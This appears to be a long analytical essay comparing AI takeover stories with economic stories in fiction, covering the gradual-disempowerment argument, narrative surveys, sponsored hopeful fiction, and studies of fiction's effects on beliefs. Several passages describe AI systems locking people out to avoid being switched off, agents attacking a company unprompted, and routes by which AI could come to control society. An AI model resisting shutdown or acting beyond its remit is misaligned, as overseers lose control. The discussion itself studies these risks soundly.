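The starting point is realistic. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. In the example it falls to 37.5%, far outside that experience. Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output, so workers as a group lose whenever

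new share × new output < old share × old output

With a share of 37.5%, output would have to reach 160 for the workers to earn 60 again. If AI doubled output to 200, they would earn 75, more than at the start, even though their share had fallen. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much output grows, which is why people who expect enormous growth from AI often worry less about wages.

The example also leaves out that many workers own shares through their pensions, and that prices could fall, so that 45 buys more than it used to. Somebody also has to buy the extra output. If the owners neither spend nor invest their 75, sales drop and the boom may stop. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* relies on this mechanism, which economists have disputed.

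Since the total has grown, nobody needs to lose. The owners could give 15 to the workers, restoring wages to 60, and still have 60 themselves, 50% more than they had originally. Blomkamp's station and Brain's America could both afford a similar transfer, but in these stories the people who would have to agree to it have no reason to.

### Stories of shared ownership

Brain tries to solve this in the second half of *Manna*. The narrator has lost his job as a school administrator, and robots have taken him to a windowless brown block that houses people on welfare. Two women visit him there from the Australia Project, whose founder, Eric Renson, saw what robots would do to America and set up a corporation to do the opposite. Renson raised $1 trillion by selling one billion shares at $1,000 each, and spent about $600 billion of it on everything a billion people would need, including $250 billion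 for land in the Australian outback. Robots do the work, and each shareholder gets 1,000 credits a week. A house costs 100 to 500 credits, and a new outfit costs 6.

In the example above, Brain would give each of the 100 people an equal share of the owners' 75. Each worker would then have 0.50 in wages and 0.75 in profits, almost twice the original income, and losing the wages later would matter much less.

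The narrator gets out only because his father bought two shares long before, and his roommate gets out on the spare one. Their neighbours stay in the block because they did not buy in while they still had money. The remedy works only for people who had the foresight and the $1,000 to buy a share, and Brain says little about the fact that most of the people who need it can no longer afford it.

Brain is also relaxed about surveillance in the Australia Project, though he treats America's cameras and phone taps, which make protest impossible, as the tools of a dictatorship. Nothing in the Project is anonymous, a log records every walk to the park, and the authorities detain and re-educate people who break the rules. The narrator later gets an implant that connects him directly to the network. As a safeguard, the system also logs who looks at the logs. Still, someone has to enforce the rules,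 and equal shares alone do not stop that person from becoming powerful.

Other novelists have more deliberately treated material abundance and power as separate questions. In *The Dispossessed* (1974), Ursula K. Le Guin describes a moon where nobody owns anything and computers help to match people to jobs. Life there is poor, and public opinion does much of what bosses and police do elsewhere. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, describe a rich society without money, where people do as they like and superintelligent machines called Minds make most of the important decisions. The Culture has largely solved the problem of inequality, but it is much less clear whether its human citizens control their own future.

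### Is the fear of AI really a fear of companies?

Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, has argued for years that economic stories describe the real danger and that takeover stories are distorted versions of them. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Chiang points out that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth single-mindedly, trying to destroy their competitors and ignoring the damage. He thinks that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He accepts that the people who fear AI are probably sincere, but thinks we can learn about them from their fear, not about machines.

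Chiang extended the argument in a 2021 conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, which the blog kottke.org excerpted under the title *Ted Chiang*. He thought people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income, because most of what they fear is that companies will use it to lay them off. TIME's profile, *Ted Chiang*, describes a later essay in which he warned that without changes to the economy, AI threatens to worsen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a technology oligarchy. In Gamereactor's *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*, he says the question in science fiction used to be whether you should let a machine make your decisions, but today's question is whether you should let Amazon make them. He regards generative AI as a tool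 of corporate power, not a thinking machine.

Much of this is persuasive. *Manna* passes the Denmark test easily. If Burger-G's workers had a secure income that didn't depend on their employer, Manna would lose most of its hold over them, because they could afford to take off the headset. *Player Piano* does less well, because Vonnegut's workers already have something like Denmark's economic security and are still unhappy.

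Takeover arguments are harder for Chiang to answer. The warehouse system from the argument about off switches could belong to a cooperative of the pickers, in a country with free health care, and still have the aim of getting a big order out on time. If the argument was sound for the company's system, the cooperative's system would also do better by locking the pickers out, because the argument doesn't depend on who owns the system.

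Ownership affects the odds that someone builds such a system and puts it in charge too early. A company in a race has reasons to skip tests, while a cooperative without rivals could take its time. So Chiang has a good answer to people who treat a reckless race as inevitable. In an interview with the art journal e-flux (2024), he quotes Le Guin's remark about capitalism: "Its power seems inescapable. So did the divine right of kings." But governments race too, as in *Colossus*, where one hands its missiles to a computer because it fears the Soviet Union.

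Chiang's other argument in the 2017 essay is about insight, which he describes as the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He finds it odd that an AI could outthink humanity and yet never ask this about its pursuit of strawberries. But a system has to judge a plan by some standard, and if that standard is the number of strawberries, it will judge the plan to be good. Chiang's own example of corporations also supports his opponents. He grants that the people who run them are capable of insight, but says that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If clever people can see the harm and carry on because of their incentives, then we can't count on a machine's cleverness to protect us either.

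The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), comparing Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concludes that stars are the real fusion plants, so nobody will ever build a fusion plant. The resemblance between a corporation and a dangerous AI may well be real, but it doesn't make the AI impossible. It could even be evidence for the danger, since governments have often struggled to control corporations, which are slow and made up of people. Chiang's diagnosis does have some force against people who fear AI only because the strawberry story feels plausible, because he explains why it would feel plausible to a technology executive even if it were false.

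According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang also thinks an "intelligence explosion", in which programs endlessly design better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. This would answer stories in which a machine goes from harmless to unstoppable within days. But the argument has nothing to do with capitalism, and a takeover that took twenty years would not need an intelligence explosion.

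### Comparing the two kinds

| | Takeover stories | Economic stories |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm | A machine, usually after its makers misjudge it | Owners, through machines that mostly obey |
| How fast | Often within days (*Terminator 2*) | Over years (about fifty in *Manna*) |
| To whom | Everyone, owners included | People who live on wages, while owners gain |
| Who could stop it | A few people near the switch | Workers, voters and lawmakers, or the owners themselves |
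| Remedy the ending suggests | Destroy the machine, or never build it | Share what it produces (*Elysium*, *Manna*), or make peace with the owner (*Metropolis*) |

The endings of the economic stories don't fit their harms well. The damage takes years and comes from thousands of ordinary decisions, but in *Elysium* one upload reverses it, and in *Sleep Dealer* the only victory is a single drone strike. None of the five main works here ends with a successful labor strike or a new law, although workers have usually won higher wages in these ways. Filmmakers have obvious reasons to prefer more dramatic endings.

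### How lost work could become lost control

Čapek joined the two kinds of story by having the cheap workers rebel. Kulveit and colleagues join them without a rebellion, in an account where people lose influence once nobody needs their work. At present, firms make what people want because workers spend their wages. Even dictators have to keep enough soldiers and officials content, because they might refuse an order. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the police, these checks weaken together, and people have to rely almost entirely on voting.

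Brain had already dramatised much of this. The unemployed in *Manna* can't riot, because cameras cover nearly every public space and robots do the policing. America still holds elections, but only candidates the rich support appear on the ballot. The narrator's roommate says that the rich no longer need them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a study of how AI catastrophes might develop, includes a flowchart of a similar sequence, in which AI spreads because it is capable, people lose their jobs and cannot afford to live, and humans lose control.

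In Brain's story, the rich stay in charge and their robots stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put pressure on the owners too. A firm whose directors insist on checking each decision will fall behind one that lets its AI systems decide, and eventually the decisions may be too fast and complicated for any human to follow. Owners may lose power even if they keep their property and each AI does exactly what somebody asked. Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

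Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which match the two cases in the wage example. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment might be quite pleasant, somewhat like life in the Culture, but Kulveit and colleagues still count a permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe.

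This complicates Chiang's Denmark test and every story that ends with sharing. If the government pays everyone's income from taxes on AI companies, people depend on the government, but it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. On this view, Denmark is generous partly because it depends on its citizens, and a basic income moves the problem from the economy to the state. The researchers support taxing AI revenue and keeping people in charge of important decisions, but they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

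The process may not run so smoothly. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, probably because it was already a stable one, so strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that Norway still taxes its workers and that pensioners live among people whose labour the state needs, so neither case tests what happens when almost nobody's labour matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because a country with mass unemployment might have riots, a collapse in spending or a government that nationalises the data centres, and any of these could interrupt the investment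 that AI progress depends on.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where influence comes from, people have the most influence early, while employers still need them. When Manna started firing people, Burger-G could not have run for a day without its staff. Brain's characters never strike, for the practical reason that Manna keeps them apart. A friend of the narrator's who works in a giant store notices that Manna staggers everyone's breaks and plans everyone's routes so that he can work a whole shift without meeting a colleague.

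## Which kind of story is told more, and who is trying to change that?

"Told more" can mean that writers produce more of one kind of story or that more people see it. *Manna*, in which a machine holds down wages, and *Terminator 3*, in which a machine starts a war, both came out in 2003, and a list of that year's AI fiction would count each once. But Brain put his novella online for free, while the film took more than $400 million at the box office, so tens of millions of people saw the film and far fewer read the novella. Researchers know something about what writers produce and much less about audiences. None of the main studies sorted its works into takeover and economic stories, so any answer has to rely on counts made for other purposes.

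### What researchers have counted

The best-known catalogue of AI stories, Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, most of them Western and in English. It sorts them into four hopes, each paired with a fear, and argues that the idea of control links each pair. It does not count how many stories are hopeful and how many are fearful.

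| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Takeover stories clearly belong under uprising, but economic stories fit less well. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) summarises obsolescence as people losing their sense of purpose and self-worth when nobody needs their labour. That describes *Player Piano*, but not the warehouse pickers, who still have jobs and have lost part of their pay. No fear in the table is about a few people owning the machines. The closest entry is dominance, which Cave and Dihal list as a hope. In *Elysium*, it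 is a hope for the people on the space station and a fear for everyone below. The table has as many hopes as fears because Cave and Dihal sorted them into pairs, so it can't show which kind writers prefer.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) analyses 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Seven experts from a Japanese association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, helped choose the AIs. Two experts scored them on traits such as language, learning, human shape and friendliness to people, using a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Their scores agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.86. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, and found four types: human-like characters such as Astro Boy, "buddies"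 such as HAL that usually take the form of a vehicle or a tool, networked "infrastructure" such as Skynet, and simple machines that do one job inflexibly.

| First published | Human-like | Buddy | Infrastructure | Simple machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–1945 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1946–1995 | 32 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 74 |
| 1996–2019 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 29 |

Human-like characters are the largest group overall, at 40%, but infrastructure overtakes them after 1995. The trend is rough, because the paper's text gives slightly different totals for the three periods than its table does. The trend also doesn't favour either kind of story, since Skynet is infrastructure and Manna, a network that runs shops and restaurants, probably would be too.

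Fictional AIs do a lot of work, most commonly housework for the human-like ones and facility management for those that are infrastructure. Osawa and colleagues recorded what each AI did, but not who had done the job before or what happened to those people, which one would need to know to identify an economic story.

The human-like AIs average 0.84 for friendliness and the infrastructure 0.82, while the buddies and simple machines average a little under 0.6. Weighted by group size, the average is about 0.73, so most AIs in the sample get on with people fairly well. This could mean that the hostile robot is less typical of science fiction than people think. But a friendly machine like Manna can still put people out of work, and the scores don't reflect how often a type of AI is repeated. When several AIs had similar characteristics, the experts kept only the original, so Skynet and ten imitations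 would count once. The sample also contains 93 novels and only seven films, and 107 of the 115 AIs come from Japan or the United States.

The best source on films is *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025). The researchers searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and AI, found 113, and collected 565 pages of synopses. A program called Alceste split the text into short passages and assigned 73% of them to groups based on shared vocabulary. The researchers then named the groups.

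The largest group, "antagonist", makes up 27% of the classified text. Its typical words include "grab", "door", "shoot" and "gun", and it comes mainly from the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The next largest, "support", makes up 22% and comes mostly from *Star Wars*, where robots help the heroes fight. The others are about the making of artificial people (17%), missions to save humanity (14%), systems that dictate people's behaviour, as in *The Matrix* (12%), and government or military computers, as in *Colossus* (8%). None of the groups is about lost jobs or wages.

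This is the closest thing to a count showing that takeover stories are told more often. If we add the *Matrix* and *Colossus* groups to the antagonists, up to 47% of the classified text might be about machines that fight or rule people. That figure is probably too high, since the *Colossus* group also includes Woody Allen's comedy *Sleeper*.

The method has a bias, though, probably against economic stories. Synopses describe gunfights in the same few words, so a program that looks for shared vocabulary finds them easily, while a synopsis might describe lost work in dozens of ways. Long synopses count for more than short ones, and 21 of the 113 films belong to the *Star Wars*, *Terminator* and *Transformers* series. The list omits *Elysium* and *Sleep Dealer* but includes *District 9*, a film about stranded aliens by the director of *Elysium*. In many economic stories the machines are in the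 background, so people may not think of the films as being about AI.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed leading scholars from several disciplines about which stories are missing. They describe the dominant stories as split between threat and a short-sighted faith in technical solutions, and note that the main storytellers (large technology companies, popular media and science fiction authors) represent particular groups with particular motives. These are informed impressions, and people who study AI may notice different gaps than warehouse workers would.

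Paolo Bory, Simone Natale and Christian Katzenbach distinguished in 2025 between "strong" AI narratives, about future machines that equal or surpass people, and "weak" ones, about systems that already exist. They want weak narratives to have a more central place in public debate. Most takeover stories are strong, but economic stories can be either. *Player Piano* depends on machines that outdo nearly everyone, whereas in 2003 a restaurant chain could have built something like the first version of Manna. So if the public mostly hears strong narratives, it will miss some economic stories, but not all.

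### Why takeover is easier to film

A takeover is easier to dramatize than a gradual loss of wages. In the warehouse, the system locks the doors on a particular night, the technician has to reach the power supply, and the audience knows when it is over. The picker's wage falls one payday and a little more the next year, and no scene resolves it. The cause is also hard to film, because competition between employers can't be shown as a single character. Directors of economic stories tend to add a visible event, such as the flood in *Metropolis*.

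The Terminator's metal skull is also easy to reuse. It fits on a poster or a toy, and the studio could bring the killer robots back for five sequels because someone can always build another AI. Newspaper picture editors want an image that readers will immediately recognise as AI, and a photograph of servers wouldn't do that. When British newspapers put the Terminator next to articles about AI safety, its image reached people who had never seen the film. Economic stories rarely produce an image that can be used this way.

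Peiro and colleagues add that many films favour special effects over serious thought about people and technology. These reasons are all plausible, but critics give them after the fact. A better test would compare the scripts studios rejected with those they made, but nobody seems to have done this.

The need for a villain also explains less than it seems to. It explains why films rarely blame competition or interest rates, but not why they would blame a computer more often than the employer who bought it. A greedy employer can be a villain too, and films have had good ones since Joh Fredersen in *Metropolis*.

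### Executives as villains

In *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, Andrew Chow (2026) of TIME describes a slew of recent films about tech villains. He thinks they could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* is about the employee who leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021, and Luca Guadagnino has filmed the story of Sam Altman's dismissal and return as head of OpenAI. Jesse Armstrong's earlier television film *Mountainhead* (2025) is about four technology moguls who stay in a mountain house while fake videos from one man's platform set off riots around the world.

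These films shift the blame from the machine to its owner, as Ted Chiang has long wanted, but that doesn't make them economic stories. The harm in *Mountainhead* is political violence, and the Facebook documents were largely about what the company knew about how its products affected users. A viewer could come away intensely disliking technology executives without having thought about wages. The films could still matter to economic risk because they show a few people with enormous power and nobody to stop them.

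### Newspapers, computer scientists and other countries

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites one study of articles from the New York Times and related content that found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI over time, and another that found no support for the idea that news coverage is negative. These findings are some evidence that films had not made journalists gloomy about AI. But both studies predate ChatGPT, and coverage may have changed a great deal since. They also measured only the tone of the text, so a cheerful article illustrated with a metal skull could count as optimistic.

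Computer scientists also draw more on friendly robots. Mubin, Wadibhasme and Jordan (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, analysed 121 mentions of fictional robots in research papers and found that most were neutral or utopian. Philosophical papers mentioned fictional robots more often than technical papers did. An engineer who cites a helpful robot may be borrowing a design idea, so the mentions show which stories researchers find useful rather than which ones they have watched.

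The mix of stories that people see also depends on where they live. Peiro and colleagues cite a 2020 report on the world film market, in which American films take 92.5% of the American market and 69% of the European market. China and India sold the most cinema tickets in 2019, about 1.7 billion and 1.6 billion, but their films circulate mostly at home. A count of English-language films therefore reflects fairly well what French audiences see, but not what Indian audiences see.

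Bode and colleagues studied this directly, but only for weapons. In December 2022 and January 2023 they surveyed the public in France, India, Japan and the United States through the polling company YouGov. They adapted four of Cave and Dihal's themes (dominance, uprising, alienation and gratification) to military AI. People in all four countries shared the narratives found in English-language popular culture, with some variation, but the researchers also found distinct narratives, particularly in India and Japan.

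Bode and colleagues did not aim for results that generalise to other countries, and they warn that a narrative does not translate directly into a view about regulation. They also left out ease and obsolescence, which made sense for a study of weapons, so their survey can't show whether stories about lost work carry over between countries as well as stories about killer robots do. Stories about lost work may not, because losing a job means something different in a country with generous unemployment benefits, while the danger from an armed robot is much the same everywhere.

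There is little data on audience size. Kelley and colleagues mention a 2016 CBS poll in which about four in five respondents had seen at least one AI film from a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, a category too broad to show what films contribute. No comparable figure exists for *Manna* or *Player Piano*, but both probably reached a much smaller share of people.

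The evidence suggests that in films widely seen in America and Europe, AI is more often an armed enemy than a cause of lower pay. Written science fiction is much more mixed, and many of its machines are pleasant.

### Paying for different stories

Several organisations think the mix of stories is wrong and have offered money to change it. The Future of Life Institute, which was tired of seeing the Terminator in articles about its work, has run contests for both kinds of story. Its Worldbuilding Competition offered up to $100,000 in prizes to teams that could describe a plausible and attractive world in 2045, several years after the arrival of AI as capable as people. Scientific American lists some of the results, including a world where a central AI distributes goods fairly, one with digital nations without borders, and one where AI programs argue for peace.

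The institute also partnered with Hollywood, Health & Society, an organisation that works with the entertainment industry, to create the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts in which AI serves people fairly. The winning script from the first contest, in 2022, is about a murder that shakes a town where AI meets everyone's needs equally. The murder plot is a sensible answer to the usual complaint that utopias are dull.

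In 2024 the institute ran a contest, Superintelligence Imagined, for creative work explaining the risks of AI far more capable than people. The grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, about television writers whose bosses want a superintelligent AI as the next season's villain. The writers keep finding that a realistic one would win. The film is still a takeover story, but it tries to correct the way other films tell it.

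The largest prize is more recent. In March 2026 Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs competitions for inventors, launched the Future Vision XPRIZE for optimistic science fiction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, reports that Google backs it along with 100 Zeros, an initiative of the talent company Range Media Partners, and that the investor Cathie Wood is a sponsor. Filmmakers submit a trailer or short film of three minutes with a positive vision of the future. The money breaks down like this:

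- $100,000 for each of five finalists, or $500,000 in all
- $2.5 million for the winner to make a full-length film
- $500,000 in other prizes

Diamandis argues that people will not want a future they have only seen go wrong. "I challenge you to talk about one positive movie about technology," he told Fortune. But such movies exist. The sample that Peiro and colleagues used includes *Big Hero 6* and *The Iron Giant*, and their second-largest group consists of films where robots help people. His own example, *Star Trek*, supports his case better. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* credits such fiction with imagining handheld communicators and video calls long before they existed, although it is hard to know how much sooner anyone built them as a result.

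Diamandis objects to *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, but the fears Quiroz-Gutierrez describes around the launch were about work. Block, the payments company, had just laid off 4,000 people, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had cited what AI tools could do. Someone who lost a job at Block can fear the future without having seen such films, and friendlier robots on screen would not address the reason for that fear.

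XPRIZE (2026) scheduled the final for 25 September in Los Angeles and named four judges: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Rod Roddenberry (the son of *Star Trek*'s creator) and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. The winner was *The Gifted*, which had an AI-generated trailer. Diamandis had said he did not want an AI to write a script and make the film "without a human in the loop". The trailer does not necessarily break that rule, since a person can direct an AI closely. But a prize meant to make people hopeful about technology went to a trailer that shows how a film might be made without actors and crews, who are among the workers most worried about AI taking their jobs.

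There are hardly any measured results, and none of these sponsors seems to have tested whether the entries changed anyone's view of AI. In TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*, the site's AI editor admired the technical achievement of *The Gifted* but said the trailer left him not wanting to watch the film. He also quoted a company that makes film-planning software, which found that Google searches for "movies with no AI" had risen 345% in a month, against 112% for "movies made with AI". He rightly warned against reading much into the numbers, since a 345% rise from very few searches still leaves few searches.

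Google also commissions films itself. In 2025 it and Range Media Partners started AI on Screen, a programme for short films about people and AI. One of the first was Michael Keaton's *Sweetwater*, in which a man visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother. The film is about grief rather than AI takeover or economic harm. If sponsors fund many films like this, they could change what people associate with AI without addressing either fear.

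### Does the money buy a favourable picture?

An obvious objection is that companies that sell AI are paying for stories that make people like it. One of the scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed spoke of a "story crisis", with people telling stories about AI to further particular agendas. *AI and the power of narratives*, published by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, argues that when governments and civil society don't teach people about AI, technology companies do, and their dominance keeps AI in a positive light. The XPRIZE fits this pattern, because Google helps fund it and a Google vice president helps choose the winner.

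The objection doesn't depend on any sponsor interfering, because a competition whose brief asks for positive visions will not pick a story like *Player Piano* or the first half of *Manna*, however honest the judges are. Stephenson is also not known for cheerful futures.

Defenders can reply that the studios behind killer-robot films also have a financial interest, in selling tickets, and nobody mistakes those films for neutral. The sums are also small. *Terminator: Dark Fate* reportedly cost about $185 million, over 70 times what the XPRIZE winner gets to make a feature. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute makes a practical argument too, that people can't reduce a risk they can't imagine or steer towards a good future they can't imagine. If bad AI futures come to mind much more easily than good ones, as Vicsek and Pinter's work suggests, then paying for stories about good ones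 might be a reasonable correction.

The reply works fairly well for takeover stories, because the existing films are lopsided and often wrong. It works less well for economic stories, because there are few on screen to balance, and hopeful ones tend to begin after the owners have agreed to share. The Worldbuilding entry in which an AI distributes goods fairly does not have to show who gave up what, or why they agreed to. Javorsky's own questions also start from that point, since they are about finding purpose "in a world of shared abundance".

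A hopeful brief doesn't require that, though. A film in which warehouse pickers strike, win a share of the savings and keep the machine would be a positive vision of technology, with an ending that *Metropolis*, *Elysium* and *Manna* all lack. If a company that sells AI paid for that film, the objection would be much weaker.

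## Does fiction about AI change what people believe?

Peter Diamandis and the Future of Life Institute pay for hopeful stories because they expect stories to change what people believe about AI. Psychologists have good reasons to think they can, but researchers who have studied fiction about AI have found less influence than the sponsors, or the critics of *The Terminator*, would expect. Most of these researchers also could not separate a film's effect from the tastes of the people who chose to watch it.

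### How a story could change a belief

People absorbed in a story tend to look for flaws less than people reading an argument do, because they are picturing the scene and caring about the characters, and because stopping to object would spoil the story. In a 2000 paper, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption narrative transportation. They gave people a story about a murder in a shopping mall, and the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to what the story implied and thought better of its protagonist. Similarly, a viewer of *Terminator 2* who fears for the heroine is unlikely to ask why a computer would have to become self-aware before it defended itself. Existing beliefs may explain part of the link between absorption and belief, though, because a story is easier to become absorbed in if you already find it believable.

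People also pick up information from fiction, some of it false. *Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) describes experiments in which readers used both correct and incorrect information from a story to answer questions about the real world soon afterwards. Rapp and colleagues (2014) found that readers relied on such information less when the story was a fantasy than when it had an ordinary setting. If this holds for films, people should pick up less information about AI from a takeover story with time travellers than from an economic story set in a burger restaurant.

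A single film might have little effect on what people believe, but many people have seen the same plot repeatedly. Television researchers call the gradual effect of this repetition "cultivation." People tend to base their opinions on what comes to mind easily, and frequently seen images come to mind easily. On this account, the mix of stories a person watches over the years matters much more than any one film. Someone who grew up on *Star Wars*, for example, has seen mostly helpful robots.

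A story's effect on beliefs can also grow after the story ends. People discount claims in a novel because they know it is made up, but they may remember a claim after forgetting where it came from, and then they stop discounting it. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) found that readers' beliefs had moved further towards a fictional story's claims two weeks after reading it than immediately afterwards. This delayed effect is probably stronger for details than for whole plots. A viewer might forget that a film gave her the idea that military computers can launch missiles unaided, but hardly anyone who pictures a robot uprising forgets that it comes from the movies.

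People can also use a story as shorthand without believing it. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) noticed that people in British focus groups on new technologies mostly used fiction to illustrate what they meant rather than as a source of facts. Journalists do this too. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion from September 2026, the host Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. He used *The Matrix* to explain how he felt after an AI whistleblower told him that a rogue system could dominate humanity. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel compared *Ex Machina* with the recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by a large group of AI agents that nobody had told to attack it. He thought that in both cases people could not tell how the machine would behave.

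Brumfiel's comparison takes a few seconds, and anyone who knows the film understands it. It also draws attention to one part of the event. *Ex Machina* has one charming robot in a locked house, so a listener who pictures Ava will probably think about hidden motives rather than who was supposed to be supervising the agents. Brumfiel could use the films without believing them. He did not think a *Terminator* scenario was coming just yet, and he complained that the human batteries in *The Matrix* make no sense thermodynamically.

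### What stories do in general

In a meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined the results of many experiments on persuasion by stories. On average, reading or watching a story moved people's beliefs, attitudes and intentions towards its point of view, with correlations of roughly 0.2. If half of a group saw a story and half of the whole group ended up agreeing with its message, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that about 60% of those who saw the story agreed, compared with 40% of those who did not.

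That effect is modest, but useful if millions of people see the story. It may not apply to *The Terminator*, because researchers often test stories written to make a point, about health for example, and James Cameron made the film as commercial entertainment.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on fiction closer to the films in question: dystopian stories, the genre of *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violence, can be justified. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories lowered people's trust in government or their confidence that they can affect politics, contrary to the conventional wisdom.

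Their experiments predate ChatGPT by several years and were about dystopian fiction in general, not AI. The villain of a dystopia is usually a regime, as in *Elysium*. If the result carries over, it probably applies more to economic stories than to takeover stories, where there may be no government left to rebel against. A viewer of *Elysium* might become more sympathetic to sabotage but no more interested in a wage floor. The experiments also found no effect on trust, which is a reason not to infer a story's effect on people from how gloomy it is.

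### Killer robots

Weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision are easily linked to films about killer robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses this link in its name, and opponents accuse such activists of scaring the public with science fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in a survey experiment, which they summarised on the politics site Good Authority in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that the films were fresh in their minds.

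Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not change people's opinions. The order of the questions also made no difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban was the same whether she named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it neutrally. She concluded that the activists were channelling fears people already had.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they had first answered questions about films. They found this only among the most devoted fans. Few respondents cited science fiction when explaining their views in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

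These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a scary label creates fear of such weapons. They are weaker evidence about films, because the film questions only reminded people of what they had seen, and someone who has known about the Terminator since childhood may not need reminding. The study could also have missed a slight effect, since with about 500 people in each half of the sample, a difference of less than about six percentage points would not have been statistically significant. And most Americans already opposed these weapons, which left less room for any story to make them more opposed.

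### Two American surveys from 2020

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked how often people watched science fiction. They also asked whether people supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether, and combined these three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). After adjusting for age, education, politics and other differences, they found that regular science fiction viewers were no more or less supportive than other people in March, and that their support changed no differently by the autumn.

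Support differed within smaller groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' model estimated support at 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. But among the fans, estimated support was 1.77 for those who often discussed technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made menacing films seem exaggerated, while conversations kept returning to those films because they are more fun to talk about. This is a plausible guess, but one made after the fact. The three combinations they tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

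They also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers", and 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. Only 56 people mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, and 38 mentioned lost jobs. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a film, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits. Many answers were only a word or two long, so the survey may have missed fears that people would have expressed in longer answers.

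In a 2021 experiment summarised by Brewer and colleagues, members of the same team assigned people pictures and short texts about AI. Support for AI was highest among people who read about its benefits alongside pictures of friendly robots, and lowest among those who read about its dangers alongside images such as Skynet. This is some evidence that frightening pictures in news coverage affect support for AI, at least when the article is also frightening, but the experiment did not test the effect of stories.

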